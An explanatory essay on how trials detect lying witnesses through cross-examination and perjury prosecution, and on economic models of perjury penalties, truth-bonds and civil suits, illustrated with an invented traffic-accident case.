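# Perjury Penalties and Cross-Examination: How Trials Detect Lies Only Some of the Time

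## How a trial tries to catch a lying witness

Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false statement under oath on a point that matters to the proceeding. Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries rely on two defences against it. During the trial, the opposing side's lawyer questions the witness, which is called cross-examination. Afterwards, a prosecutor can charge the witness with perjury. Both defences are old, but some liars get through cross-examination with their story intact, and prosecutors never hear of many lies or do not think them worth a case.

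Cross-examination developed piecemeal, according to a history by the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen that the New York trial lawyer Lloyd Paul Stryker retells in *Cross-Examination* (1952). In the later seventeenth century, English prisoners accused of treason or felony had no lawyer and questioned hostile witnesses themselves, with little effect. Courts later let a lawyer question the witnesses but not speak for the prisoner, so lawyers phrased their speeches as questions, a habit that Stephen thought had persisted. In the French courts he described, the judge did the questioning, and a party who wanted to attack a witness had to go through him, which Stephen compared to fighting by telling a proxy where to strike. In England and America, a lawyer who wants to win the case questions the witness directly.

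### The oath and the first account

In an invented case, Harris is a passenger in his brother's car when it collides with a car driven by Novak. Harris sees that his brother's light is red. Novak sues. The two drivers live in different US states and the claim is large, so the case goes to federal court. Harris decides to testify that the light was green.

The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* govern what happens next, before anyone tests what Harris says. If Novak's lawyer asks, the judge must keep Harris out of the courtroom while other witnesses testify, so that he cannot fit his story to theirs. The brother may stay because he is a party to the case. Before testifying, Harris must swear or affirm that he will tell the truth, in words meant to impress that duty on his conscience. He may testify about the light only if there is evidence that he saw it himself, but his own testimony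 can supply that evidence.

The brother's lawyer questions Harris first, in what is called direct examination. At this stage a lawyer should not normally ask leading questions, which contain their own answers, such as "The light was green, wasn't it?" The lawyer instead asks "What colour was the light?" and Harris answers that it was green. He has had months to prepare this part, and it goes well.

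### Cross-examination and repair

Novak's lawyer then cross-examines Harris. She may ask as many leading questions as she likes about whatever he covered on direct examination and anything that bears on his credibility. Stryker gave a cross-examiner four possible aims: to make the witness modify his assertions, to get something useful out of him, to show that he is mistaken or that somebody deceived him, and to discredit the witness himself. He thought the last was the most interesting and the most dangerous.

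Stryker advised lawyers not to let a lying witness repeat his story, because he knows it well and will enjoy telling it again. They should instead start in the middle, jump to one end, and then ask about surrounding details he is unlikely to have prepared, such as whether there was a car in front, whether the brother had begun to brake, or whether anyone was waiting to cross. Stryker was confident that this would expose a liar who had memorized his story. His confidence came from his experience as a trial lawyer, and lawyers are more likely to remember the liars who broke than those who didn't.

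The lawyer's best material would be an earlier statement that contradicts his testimony. Suppose Harris told a police officer at the roadside that his brother had gone through on red. The lawyer can confront him with the remark without first showing him the officer's note. If he denies it, she can call the officer, though normally only once Harris has had a chance to explain. Until now, jurors could use an unsworn remark like this to doubt Harris's testimony that the light was green, but not as proof that it was red. In April the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removes this distinction from December 1, 2026. According to the committee note that the Court sent to Congress with it, the reason is that the witness is in court, under oath, and the other side can question him about both versions. The remark may still not be enough to win the case.

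Without a police note, the lawyer has less to work with. She can bring up a past conviction for a crime of dishonesty. If the judge allows it, she can also ask whether Harris once lied on an insurance form, but if he denies it, she cannot call other evidence to prove that he did. The judge must also protect him from harassment. Stryker warned that jurors sympathise with the person on the stand, that they punish a lawyer who attacks and misses, and that hours of fruitless questions tend to reinforce the witness's original testimony. He thought that whether to cross-examine at all was perhaps the lawyer's most important decision. Harris's lie may therefore go unexposed because a prudent lawyer without solid evidence chooses not to question him.

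If the cross-examiner has damaged Harris's credibility, the brother's lawyer can question him again, on redirect examination. He can ask why Harris told the officer "red", and Harris can say that he was dazed and meant the color of the light when the officer arrived. A good cross-examiner avoids questions that would let a witness explain himself fully, so the lawyer who called him asks them on redirect. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents an economic model in which redirect restores the credibility of some honest witnesses whom the opponent had made look dishonest, but also of some dishonest witnesses whom the opponent had rightly discredited.

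### The verdict, and a separate crime

The jury then decides whether the brother was at fault. Its verdict does not normally include a finding on whether Harris lied. Jurors who find for Novak may think Harris lied, think he was confused, or simply find another witness more convincing. This is one reason we can't tell from verdicts how often trials catch liars.

Harris can be punished only if a prosecutor chooses to bring a new case. The main federal provisions are in the United States Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter. Section 1621 covers sworn falsehoods in federal proceedings generally. Section 1623, which Congress added in 1970, covers federal courts and grand juries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury* overview explains that Section 1623 removed some of the older section's proof requirements, such as the need for a second witness or corroboration. The maximum sentence under either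 section is five years in prison, except for lies to the foreign intelligence surveillance courts, where it is ten.

A prosecutor has to prove four things about Harris's answer:

- Falsity: the light was not green.
- Oath: he had sworn or affirmed, or had signed under penalty of perjury.
- Materiality: the answer could have influenced the decision. The colour of the light could, while a lie about what he had for breakfast probably could not.
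- Knowledge: he did not believe what he said.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a false statement is no less material because the people who heard it recognized it as false. Harris therefore commits the same crime whether or not the jury believes him. However, he cannot be prosecuted under Section 1623 if he admits the falsehood during the same proceeding, before it has substantially affected the proceeding or before it has become clear that it will be exposed. Section 1621 has no such provision.

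The knowledge requirement separates a lie from a mistake. Suppose a cyclist at the same crossing looked at the wrong signal and sincerely swears that the brother had a green light. His testimony is as false as Harris's, and it may harm Novak more, because he has no brother to protect. But he has committed no crime, because perjury does not cover testimony that results from what the Supreme Court called "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". The legal difference depends entirely on what each man believed, which no juror can observe.

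Because perjury requires a false statement, a witness can mislead with a true one. Samuel Bronston, who had once had a personal Swiss bank account, was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had one. He answered that his company had once had one, which was true, and a jury convicted him of perjury. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 1973. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion said that the criminal law was not "the primary safeguard against errant testimony" and that the questioner had to ask precisely. If Harris were asked whether the light was red when the car entered the crossing, he might reply, "It was green when I looked up", having looked up ten seconds earlier. Unless Novak's lawyer noticed that this answered a different question and pressed him, Harris could mislead the jury at no criminal risk.

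### Exposure, punishment and the price of a lie

Harris therefore runs two largely separate risks. If his lie is exposed at trial, he immediately loses his credibility and his brother may lose the case, with no prosecutor needed. Formal punishment comes months or years later, if at all, and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. He may never be charged even if jurors disbelieve him, and he could still be charged if they believe him but a recording from another car's dashboard camera turns up the next year.

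Three rates describe the situation. The exposure rate, *d*, is the chance that the judge or jury will recognise a lie as a lie during the trial. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that they will take an honest witness for a liar. The punishment rate, *p*, is the chance that a lie under oath will lead to a formal sanction. If *S* is the size of the penalty, the expected sanction is *p* × *S*, the penalty discounted by how seldom it falls. With *g* for what the witness gains from the lie, the simplest condition for deterrence is

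*g* ≤ *p* × *S*.

To deter lying, the expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain from the lie. Suppose, using invented figures, that saving his brother is worth $20,000 to Harris, and that he would regard a conviction, including prison, as equivalent to losing $500,000. If one lie in a thousand led to punishment, the expected sanction would be $500, one-fortieth of what he gains by lying. To deter him, *p*, the probability of punishment, would have to rise to 4 in 100, or the penalty would have to feel like losing $20 million. Some economists would avoid relying on prosecutors by using a truth-bond, money that a witness deposits and forfeits if the testimony later proves wrong.

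This simple condition leaves out the trial itself. A lie pays only if it survives questioning, so Harris should expect (1 − *d*) × *g*, less whatever exposure costs him when it happens. Call that cost *c*. The fuller condition is

(1 − *d*) × *g* − *d* × *c* ≤ *p* × *S*.

If *c* is $5,000, for the embarrassment and the damage to his reputation, and the expected sanction stays at $500, Harris tells the truth only if *d* is at least 0.78. At a *d* of one half, the lie is still worth $7,500 to him before he subtracts the $500. When punishment is this rare, almost all of the deterrence has to come from the questioning. This calculation assumes that Harris has no conscience, is risk-neutral, and knows the rates. Real witnesses have to guess the rates, and some would not lie for any amount of money.

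### Why honest witnesses have to be doubted

A jury could raise *d* by disbelieving more witnesses, but it would risk disbelieving more honest ones, because they also make mistakes under questioning. A pedestrian who saw the red light clearly may, during an hour of leading questions, contradict herself about how far away she stood and which way she was walking. Liars contradict themselves more often than honest witnesses on average, but the two groups overlap. Suppose a hundred honest witnesses and a hundred liars go through the same cross-examination, and the jury counts their contradictions. The figures are again invented.

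| Jury disbelieves a witness after | Liars disbelieved (*d*) | Honest witnesses disbelieved (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 contradiction or more | 75 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| 2 or more | 45 in 100 | 15 in 100 |
| 3 or more | 20 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 4 or more | 8 in 100 | 0 in 100 |

To avoid disbelieving any honest witness, a jury must wait for four contradictions, and it will then miss 92 of every 100 liars. Acting on fewer contradictions catches more liars but also means disbelieving some honest witnesses. How many depends partly on how common lying is. If 100 of 1,000 witnesses lie and the jury acts on two contradictions, it will disbelieve 45 liars and 135 honest people, so three in four of the witnesses it disbelieves are telling the truth. Better questions can improve every row of the table by separating liars more clearly from honest witnesses, while a change in the jury's suspicion only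 changes which row applies.

The best-known claim about cross-examination comes from John Henry Wigmore, the author of the leading American treatise on evidence, who called it "beyond any doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". People quote that line far more often than his caveat that a skilful lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood". He also granted that cross-examination might in more than one sense have taken the place of torture in medieval procedure. Wigmore was claiming that *d* is high, but he conceded that *f* is above zero and can depend more on the lawyer's skill than on the witness's honesty. He thought "proper control" could remedy the abuse, and modern trials have some controls, such as objections, the judge's duty to prevent harassment, and redirect.

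Not everyone has shared Wigmore's confidence in cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi quote the legal historian John Langbein, who called Wigmore's praise of it "nothing more than an article of faith". They also cite Judge Marvin Frankel's complaint that skilled cross-examiners use tricks to make truthful people look like liars. Their model implies that cross-examination without redirect can make decisions worse. Wigmore himself admitted that lawyers seldom reflect on why the method works. In the famous passage, he supported his claim by saying that experienced lawyers had probably never doubted it, but those lawyers see the verdict and seldom learn for certain who was lying.

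## Models of the perjury penalty

A liar who gets through cross-examination still risks a perjury charge, and economists have a standard way of working out how heavy that threat has to be. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789, and to Gary Becker, who put the problem in formal economic terms in 1968. Solved for the size of the penalty, the condition *g* ≤ *p* × *S* becomes

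*S* ≥ *g* / *p*.

If a lie is worth $50,000 to a witness and prosecutors punish one lie in a thousand, deterring it takes a penalty the witness considers at least as bad as losing $50 million. The usual federal maximum of five years in prison would be enough only if the witness dreaded it that much. A fine can't make up the difference, because in Polinsky and Shavell's model it can't exceed the offender's wealth, so it deters too little whenever the right fine is more than the offender has.

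Prison can punish people who have no money to pay a fine, but it is expensive for the state, and the prisoner loses even more. Polinsky and Shavell therefore favour a fault rule when the sanction is prison, so that only people who fail to meet a set standard are punished. At least when enforcement is certain, a well-chosen threat then makes everyone meet the standard, and nobody goes to prison. Perjury law has this form, but it is hard to prove what a witness believed, which helps keep *p* low.

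### A penalty for being wrong

In *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (2000), the law professor Robert Cooter and the economist Winand Emons proposed penalising testimony that turns out to be wrong, whether the witness lied or made a mistake. This would remove the need to prove a lie.

In their model, what the witness knows is called a signal. It has a content, which is better or worse for her interests, and a precision, which is how sure she is. She testifies about both and can misreport either. One of their examples is a mother in a paternity suit who has had relationships with a poor man and a rich man. She believes that the poor man is the father, but would receive a larger award if the court thought it was the rich one. She can misreport the content by naming the rich man, and the precision by claiming to be certain. Later evidence may contradict her, such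 as an advance in biology in the mother's case or a photograph of the crossing in a traffic case. The court may then find out whether the testimony was right, but it never finds out how sure the witness was.

Perjury law gives witnesses poor incentives to tell the truth, according to Cooter and Emons. A prosecutor has to prove intent, and courts read "false" so strictly that a misleading truth escapes, as Bronston's did. Prosecutors seldom bring charges, and the penalty does not rise with what the witness stood to gain or with the chance of getting away with it. A witness whose true testimony helps him can therefore overstate his confidence without risk. One whose true testimony would hurt him can lie and add that he isn't sure, which makes a prosecution less likely. A neutral witness has a reason to sound less certain than she is, because a court is more likely to mistake a confident error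 for perjury. This effect is probably small, since Cooter and Emons could find no prosecution of a neutral witness.

They propose instead a schedule of penalties that depends on what the witness claimed and how firmly. In their example, a witness has information that is unfavourable to him but is unsure of it. Later evidence will support the unfavourable version with probability two-thirds and the favourable version with probability one-third.

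| What he testifies | Gain to him | Chance that evidence contradicts it | Penalty if it does | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, certain | 17 | 2/3 | 33 | 22 | −5 |
| Unfavourable, certain | 11 | 1/3 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Favourable, unsure | 7 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Unfavourable, unsure (the truth) | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

No lie leaves him better off than the truth, and slightly larger penalties would make every lie strictly worse. A penalty of 18 would be enough to cancel this witness's gain from a confident lie, but the full 33 is needed to deter a different witness, whose information is favourable but shaky. If evidence contradicts her only one time in three, claiming certainty gets her 17 − 11 = 6, the same as admitting doubt (7 − 1 = 6). With a penalty below 33, she would exaggerate. Emons and Cooter derive the scheme formally in *Truth-Revealing Mechanisms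 for Courts*, under the same restrictions that perjury rules face.

### What the honest witness pays

This example in dollars uses invented figures, not Cooter and Emons's, to show what such a scheme can cost honest people. A witness's view of an event is right 90% of the time. Later evidence disproves wrong testimony 5% of the time and never contradicts correct testimony. The court imposes the same penalty, *S*, on anyone whose testimony it finds wrong.

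- A liar swears to the opposite of what he saw, so his testimony is wrong 90% of the time. His chance of paying is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and his expected penalty is 0.045*S*.
- An honest witness is wrong 10% of the time. Her chance of paying is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and her expected penalty is 0.005*S*.

Lying therefore adds 0.04*S* to a witness's expected penalty. To cancel a gain of $50,000, *S* must be at least $1.25 million, a fortieth of the $50 million that perjury law would need if it punished one lie in a thousand. But when *S* is $1.25 million, an honest witness expects to lose $6,250, only because she might be mistaken.

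Better detection doesn't reduce an honest witness's expected loss. If *g* is what a lie is worth, *q* the chance that a witness saw correctly and *r* the chance that evidence disproves wrong testimony, the necessary penalty is *g* / [*r*(2*q* − 1)]. Multiplying it by her chance of paying, (1 − *q*) × *r*, gives an expected loss of *g*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1), which doesn't depend on *r*. If evidence disproved half of all wrong testimony, the penalty could fall to $125,000, but she would pay it ten times as often and still expect to lose $6,250. Her expected loss does depend on how well she saw. If her view were right only 60% of the time, she would expect to lose $100,000, twice what the lie is worth.

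A separate penalty for witnesses who claim certainty and turn out to be wrong can work better. Suppose that swearing to be sure is worth an extra $10,000 to a witness and adds $1 million to the penalty for being wrong, and that courts punish 5% of wrong testimony. A witness who is right 90% of the time faces an extra expected penalty of $5,000 and claims to be sure. A witness who is right 60% of the time faces an extra $20,000 and admits to being unsure. The court can't see how confident either witness is, but it can infer this from their choices.

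Cooter and Emons avoid much of the loss to honest witnesses by varying the penalty with the testimony and the witness's stake. The penalty is zero for the testimony that helps a witness least, and for any witness who gains nothing from testifying. In the dollar example, an honest witness whose testimony hurt her would risk no penalty. The penalty on favourable testimony could fall to about $1.11 million, because 0.045*S only has to match the $50,000. A witness whose favourable testimony was true would expect to lose about $5,600, but would still be far better off than if she had not testified. A pedestrian with no stake in the case would pay nothing for a mistake.

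Under the flat penalty, the pedestrian would lose $6,250 on average by testifying. If the law did not compel her to testify, she would do better not to come forward. Lawyers call this the chilling effect, in which fear of wrongful punishment or disbelief leads honest people to testify less or parties to gather less evidence. It is the usual reason for prosecuting perjury so seldom. Cooter and Emons think the fear is justified for neutral witnesses but not for those with much to gain. Their distinction works only if the court can tell the two kinds of witness apart.

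### Fewer witnesses, better testimony

Even a perjury penalty that never deterred honest witnesses would reduce the amount of testimony. A witness may prefer slanting his story to staying silent, and staying silent to telling the truth. If the penalty is weak, he testifies and slants his story. If it is strong enough to deter slanting, he stays silent unless the law can force him to appear, which it often can't.

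In *Perjury versus Truth Revelation*, Emons (2005) asked whether a court should tolerate perjury or set penalties that make witnesses tell the truth. In his model, a defendant decides whether to present a witness. When the penalties make truth the best policy, the defendant doesn't present a witness with unfavourable news, so the judge hears little testimony, but it is of high quality. Under perjury rules, where some witnesses lie, the testimony carries less information. In the working paper, *Perjury versus Truth-Revelation* (2001), the judge hears more testimony under perjury rules, while the published article's summary refers only to "a different amount". In both versions, a court that wants precision does better with truth-revealing penalties, and the defendant's overall chance of winning is the same under either set of rules.

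An extreme case shows how defendants as a group can do equally well when their witnesses can lie. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a witness, and that 50 of the witnesses have good news. If the perjury penalty deters all lying, only those 50 testify, and the judge believes them and infers the worst about the other 50 defendants. If there is no penalty for lying, all 100 witnesses report good news, and a judge who knows this learns nothing from their testimony. If she then decides by tossing a coin, about 50 defendants still win, but only about half of the winners have witnesses who truly have good news.

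These models depend largely on what the judge infers from silence. *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (Sanchirico 2001) illustrates this kind of inference with a number between one and ten. The true number is three, and the party who knows it wants the court to think it is as large as possible. He may give a vague answer, such as "between two and five", but he may not lie. If the court announces that it will assume the lowest number in his range, his best answer is a range that starts at three, and the court learns the truth. If he can lie, he says "ten" and the method fails. Some economists rule out lying by mentioning that perjury is a crime, which in Sanchirico's view evades the problem.

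Inferring fault from the lack of a witness can also lead to error when nobody lies. A defendant may have no witness because the street was empty, and a judge who treats this as a confession will wrongly decide against some defendants because nobody saw their accident. The more often honest defendants have no witness, the less a court should infer from the lack of one, and the more it loses when nervous witnesses stay away.

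### Truth-bonds and what they assume

To set the right penalty directly, a judge would have to know what the witness stands to gain and how likely later evidence is to contradict him. Cooter and Emons therefore suggested the truth-bond, a deposit by the witness whose size the parties negotiate. In their example, a witness gives favourable testimony but says he is unsure, and the right bond is 3. He offers 2, the opposing side demands 4, and they settle on 3 because both expect a hearing before the judge to produce that figure. An honest witness in his position would forfeit the bond one time in three, so a fair price for it is 1, which the opposing side pays. If the testimony proves wrong, the witness pays the opposing side 3.

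The price of 1 has to go to the court, because if the witness received it, a larger bond would bring him a larger payment and the threat of losing the bond would stop deterring him. Cooter and Emons concede that paying the court creates a problem they don't solve. Once the witness has testified, both sides do better by making their own deal without the court, and a witness who expects this has little reason to fear losing the bond. The opposing side may also demand an excessive bond to put an honest witness at a disadvantage. Cooter and Emons propose that the judge distinguish reasonable demands from unreasonable ones, and discount testimony only when the witness refuses a reasonable one. But the judge then needs much of the knowledge that the bond was meant to make unnecessary.

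To calculate the penalty, the court has to know what the lie is worth to the witness. That may be easy to estimate for a mother claiming an award, but Harris lies to save his brother, and nobody can put a dollar figure on that. If the court sets the $1.25 million penalty for a lie worth $50,000 and the lie is really worth $100,000, the liar still comes out $50,000 ahead on average. Cooter and Emons's mechanism also requires that a witness gain at least as much from sounding certain as from sounding unsure. An employee who has to testify that his boss attended a cartel's secret meeting would rather sound unsure. They note that their simple mechanism fails for him and refer to a technical fix.

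A witness who owns $100,000 cannot post a larger bond from his own money. In the dollar example, that bond would deter only lies worth up to $4,000. His savings would deter a $50,000 lie only if evidence disproved 62.5% of wrong testimony instead of 5%. Cooter and Emons imagine professional lenders, like those who post bail, who would assess a witness's credibility and put up the money. This helps only if the lender can recover the money from a witness who turns out to be wrong. If the lender takes a flat fee and bears the loss, the witness risks no further money by lying. A rich litigant could remove the threat in the same way by promising to cover his witness's losses. Cooter and Emons suggest treating such a promise as the crime of persuading somebody to commit perjury, but somebody would first have to discover it.

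Cooter and Emons's model assumes that the contradicting evidence is independent and correct. In a real trial, it might come from another witness with his own motives. Cooter and Emons point out that witnesses would then benefit from testifying last, and that a judge might hesitate to find a fact if the finding would cost somebody a large bond. If the judge's finding triggered the forfeiture, a witness would do best to predict whom the judge will believe and testify accordingly. A witness with weak credentials might then abandon a true account that contradicts an eminent expert.

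Even a small rate of mistaken evidence can greatly increase an honest witness's expected loss. Suppose, in the dollar example, that later evidence also wrongly contradicts 1% of correct testimony. The liar's chance of paying rises only from 0.045 to 0.046, but the honest witness's chance rises from 0.005 to 0.014. The necessary penalty becomes about $1.56 million, and the honest witness's expected loss rises from $6,250 to nearly $22,000. The people who gather the contradicting evidence may include the opposing side, which would collect the bond. Their mistakes and fabrications would mainly hurt witnesses who told the truth.

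Some testimony is hard to disprove. An economist who swears that a company's market share is below 20% can always switch to a different definition of the market. Cooter and Emons propose that the lawyer ask what proportion of economists at major universities would agree with him, given the same facts, and that the bond apply to that answer. The expert could still defend an eccentric opinion, but he would have to admit that few economists share it. A bond also does not cover facts that the witness omits because nobody asked about them.

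### Letting victims sue

Courts could also put a witness's money at risk by letting victims sue. Polinsky and Shavell argue that private suits work well when victims already know who injured them, and victims of false testimony usually do, because they were probably in the courtroom. But most common law countries bar such suits. A witness who ruins somebody's reputation by lying under oath is immune from the defamation claim that the same words would bring outside court.

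The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this immunity in *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983). Two of the plaintiffs, Vickers and Ballard, had been convicted of sexual assault in Indiana. Each sought $200,000 in damages, claiming that a policeman had falsely testified that they had been able to agree on a story before speaking to the police. The Court held that witnesses have absolute immunity from such claims, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Day v. Johns Hopkins* recounts. In 1995 Justice Simms of the Oklahoma Supreme Court followed *Briscoe* in holding that alleged perjury gives no right to sue. Australian litigants tried to avoid the rule by suing for conspiracy to give false evidence. *Civil Actions Against Witnesses Who Have Committed Perjury*, an article on the English and Australian cases, reports that the High Court of Australia seems to have ruled out such suits in 1940.

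Several lawyers have proposed changing the rule that prevents victims of perjury from suing the witness. In 1973, a committee of British jurists, alarmed by how much perjury it thought occurred, recommended that victims be able to recover damages. Eagle, in *Civil Remedies for Perjury*, proposed a right to sue in the United States and argued that American courts had given the old English rule too much weight merely because it was a precedent. *The Case Against Section 1983 Immunity for Witnesses Who Conspire*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes removing immunity only from witnesses who conspire with a state official to present perjured testimony.

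A few places already allow suits over perjury. Under the Maine Legislature's *§870. Judgment by perjury; action on case*, a party who lost a case through perjury has three years to sue the opponent, the lying witness or anyone who helped. The claim must identify the false testimony from the start. In a 1994 appeal by a defendant whom a jury had found liable under the statute, Justice Roberts of Maine's highest court called it "unique". Cooter and Emons describe the law in two other places as of 2000. South Australia had legislation that allowed suits over perjury in civil cases. Germany allowed them in principle, though its constitutional court protected parties who believed what they said. German law also made experts liable for misleading testimony in some competition cases without proof that they had lied, which is the closest existing equivalent of a penalty for being wrong. Cooter and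 Emons found that civil suits were rare even where the law permitted them.

The standard objection is that witnesses won't testify freely if the losing side can sue them afterwards. Many people who lose at trial think that somebody on the other side lied, and even an honest witness who won every such suit would have to pay for a lawyer and spend days in court. Each suit would also reopen a case that a court has already decided. Maine's experience offers some reassurance because hardly anyone there brings these suits, but for the same reason they can't have deterred much lying.

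Ordinary damages would do little to deter a lie. Suppose a lie moves $50,000 from the victim to the liar, and victims recover the money for one lie in twenty. The liar's expected damages are $2,500. To deter him, the court would have to award twenty times the victim's loss. Awards that large would encourage people with weak claims to sue and give witnesses more reason to fear being sued.

### The second trial has the same problem

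In a perjury prosecution or suit, a court must again decide who is lying. Miller (2001), in *Perjury and information weighting*, considered how the court should weigh the evidence when the accused testified as a defendant in a civil case. Some of the evidence was available when he testified, and some emerged only after the first trial. Miller concluded that the perjury rules should give greater weight to the later evidence. This reduces the defendant's incentive to lie and, to a lesser extent, makes perjury verdicts more accurate.

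Harris's brother shows why this might work. When he testifies, he knows about the skid marks and any statement to the police, and he can fit his story to them. If that evidence is weak, a perjury court that relied on it would also be bad at detecting his lie, so he can estimate his risk before deciding whether to lie. He can't adapt his story to a recording he has never heard of. The more the perjury court relies on evidence he doesn't know about, the less certain he can be that his lie is safe.

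However, courts distrust recantations, one kind of later evidence. *Recantations and the Perjury Sword* (Covey, 2016) describes witnesses who say, sometimes years after a conviction, that their trial testimony was false or mistaken. Judges are sceptical, partly because they want cases to end and partly because they tend to think the original testimony is more reliable. A recantation differs from Miller's ideal evidence because the witness chooses whether to make it, and somebody may have pressed him to. A penalty for being wrong would make honest recantations even rarer, because a witness who had posted a $1.25 million bond would have a strong reason not to recant, even if an innocent man stayed in prison.

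Sanchirico objected in a 2001 article that if the threat of a perjury charge explains why witnesses tell the truth, one still has to explain how the perjury court learns that they lied. If it learns from the evidence, the same puzzle arises in the perjury trial. He also thinks the explanation fits the facts badly, because perjury seems to be more common than it would be if the penalty deterred it. In his view, courts mostly distinguish truthful witnesses from liars in the first trial.

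His own explanation is that evidence is costly to produce, and false evidence costs more than true evidence. In his example, a regulator wants a company to follow a rule, which would cost the company $100,000. Proof of compliance costs $20,000 to produce if the company has complied and $140,000 if it hasn't. The regulator threatens a $130,000 fine for failing to produce the proof. A compliant company will spend $20,000 on the proof, while a non-compliant one will pay the fine because that is cheaper than faking the proof. Compliance therefore saves $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it costs.

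If the regulator raises the fine to $150,000, a company that broke the rule would fake the proof, so the regulator could not tell from the evidence at the hearing whether the company had complied. But faking the proof would cost the company $120,000 more than producing it honestly, so it obeys the rule. In this model the hearing deters wrongdoing without revealing the truth, because cheating is expensive even when it succeeds. If the proof cost the same for everyone, whether $50 or $1 million, the hearing would make no difference to the company's choice.

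Truthful witnesses are people who happened to be there. Their stories tend to fit together even under unexpected questions, because they describe the same event. False witnesses need coaching and may want payment for their time and risk. Sanchirico counts the threat of a perjury charge as only one part of this burden. The argument that false evidence is harder to produce is more persuasive for an elaborate fraud than for a lie like Harris's. Harris needs no payment because he is lying for his brother, and nearly everything he describes is true because he was really in the car. He only has to say "green". Unless his questioner can make that one word hard to defend, false evidence is almost as easy for him to give as true evidence.

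The regulator in the example also has to know roughly how much more it costs to fake the proof, and has to carry out its threats. Sanchirico thinks this general knowledge is easier to get than knowledge of what one company did. That seems right for a familiar kind of permit, but less obvious for a lawsuit in which every witness and story is new.

### Penalties and concealment

In the basic formula, the authorities set the chance of punishment. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objects that offenders affect it too. A heavier penalty for fraud deters some people, but it also gives those who still commit fraud a stronger reason to hide it. The resources they spend on hiding it produce nothing of value.

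When Sanchirico wrote, American politicians were calling for tougher penalties for obstruction and perjury. After frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and in 2003 the U.S. Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantial acts of obstruction. People often commit perjury to hide another wrong. Penalties for perjury discourage them from covering up that wrong, but give those who do it anyway more reason to hide the cover-up. Punishing the second cover-up would create the same problem again.

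A heavier penalty gives a liar more reason to hide the lie, which weakens the formula that began with Becker. Suppose the penalty Harris faces, *S*, rises from $500,000 to $1 million, and he responds by deleting his messages to his brother and finding a friend who will claim to have seen the green light. If those efforts cut the punishment rate, *p*, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the expected sanction is still $500, and the court hears two false witnesses instead of one. The figures are invented, and the real effect may be smaller. Deterrence would still improve if concealment were difficult or if *p* fell by less than half. But a calculation that raises *S* while holding *p* fixed will overstate how much a heavier sentence deters.

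Sanchirico concludes that well-designed investigations and trials often work better than heavier punishment. He recommends procedures that exploit the limits of memory and reasoning, and how easily agreements to lie together break down. The rule that keeps Harris out of the courtroom while other witnesses testify is a modest example, and it does not depend on a prosecutor learning about him.

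## Why a false story is hard to keep consistent

Sanchirico's preference for better procedures over heavier sentences rests on a theory of why questioning catches liars. *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error* (Sanchirico, 2004) begins with a familiar complaint about trials: witnesses notice little, remember less and are often sure of things they never saw. He accepts that these weaknesses do harm in a neutral witness, but argues that they help to expose someone who is trying to deceive a court, because a person with perfect memory and foresight would tell perfect lies.

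Courts can't avoid potential liars by hearing only neutral witnesses. People who were present and paying attention usually had a reason to be. Harris, for example, was riding with his brother. Common law courts once barred the parties and anybody else with an interest in the case from testifying. They dropped this rule in the nineteenth century, and Sanchirico thinks they did so because it silenced the people who knew what had happened.

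A court that hears such witnesses needs a test that is harder for a liar to pass than for an honest witness. Sanchirico finds fault with several possible tests. The oath makes a liar uncomfortable, though perhaps only slightly, and it may remind him how much depends on his answer. In one medieval ordeal, the accused carried a hot iron for nine paces, and the court convicted him if the burn had festered three days later. The result was hard to fake but had nothing to do with guilt. If jurors distrust witnesses who look away, liars will soon learn to hold their gaze. Signs of stress are harder to suppress, but honest witnesses are nervous too, and polygraphs have the same problem.

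Sanchirico thinks a good test must still work when every witness knows exactly what it involves. He believes the content of testimony can meet this standard, because a court can demand details and check whether they agree with each other and with the rest of the evidence, and expecting this doesn't improve a liar's memory.

### Inventing answers

Suppose Harris persuades a friend, Reed, to swear that he was standing at the crossing and saw a green light, when Reed was at home. Novak's lawyer asks him whether there was a bus at the stop. Reed has to pick an answer that fits what he has already said about where he stood, and guess whether a timetable or a camera could contradict it. He also has to think ahead, because if he says there was a bus, the lawyer may ask whether it blocked his view. He has a second or two before the pause becomes noticeable, and he must remember his answer for the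 rest of the day. A witness who was really there may not have noticed a bus, but if she did, she only has to recall it.

Psychologists whom Sanchirico cites estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and only for several seconds. A liar has to keep his answers consistent, and the number of pairs that might contradict each other grows quickly, from 10 with five answers to 190 with twenty. An honest witness's answers form just as many pairs, but they mostly agree without any effort from her. Fatigue makes lying harder. Sanchirico imagines a liar late in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) who is asked a question much like one he answered five hours earlier and cannot remember what he said.

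Two people have an even harder time keeping a false story consistent. Harris must wait outside while Reed testifies, so he can't hear whether Reed mentioned a bus. They can agree on a story beforehand, but only on the details they think of. Suppose Novak's lawyer asks each of them three questions they didn't foresee, and each question has four equally plausible answers. If they guess independently, they will agree on all three once in 64 times. Two honest witnesses who agree on any one such question 80% of the time will agree on all three about half the time, so the honest pair is about 33 times as likely to agree completely. These figures are invented, and real liars can improve their odds by guessing what the crossing is usually like at that hour.

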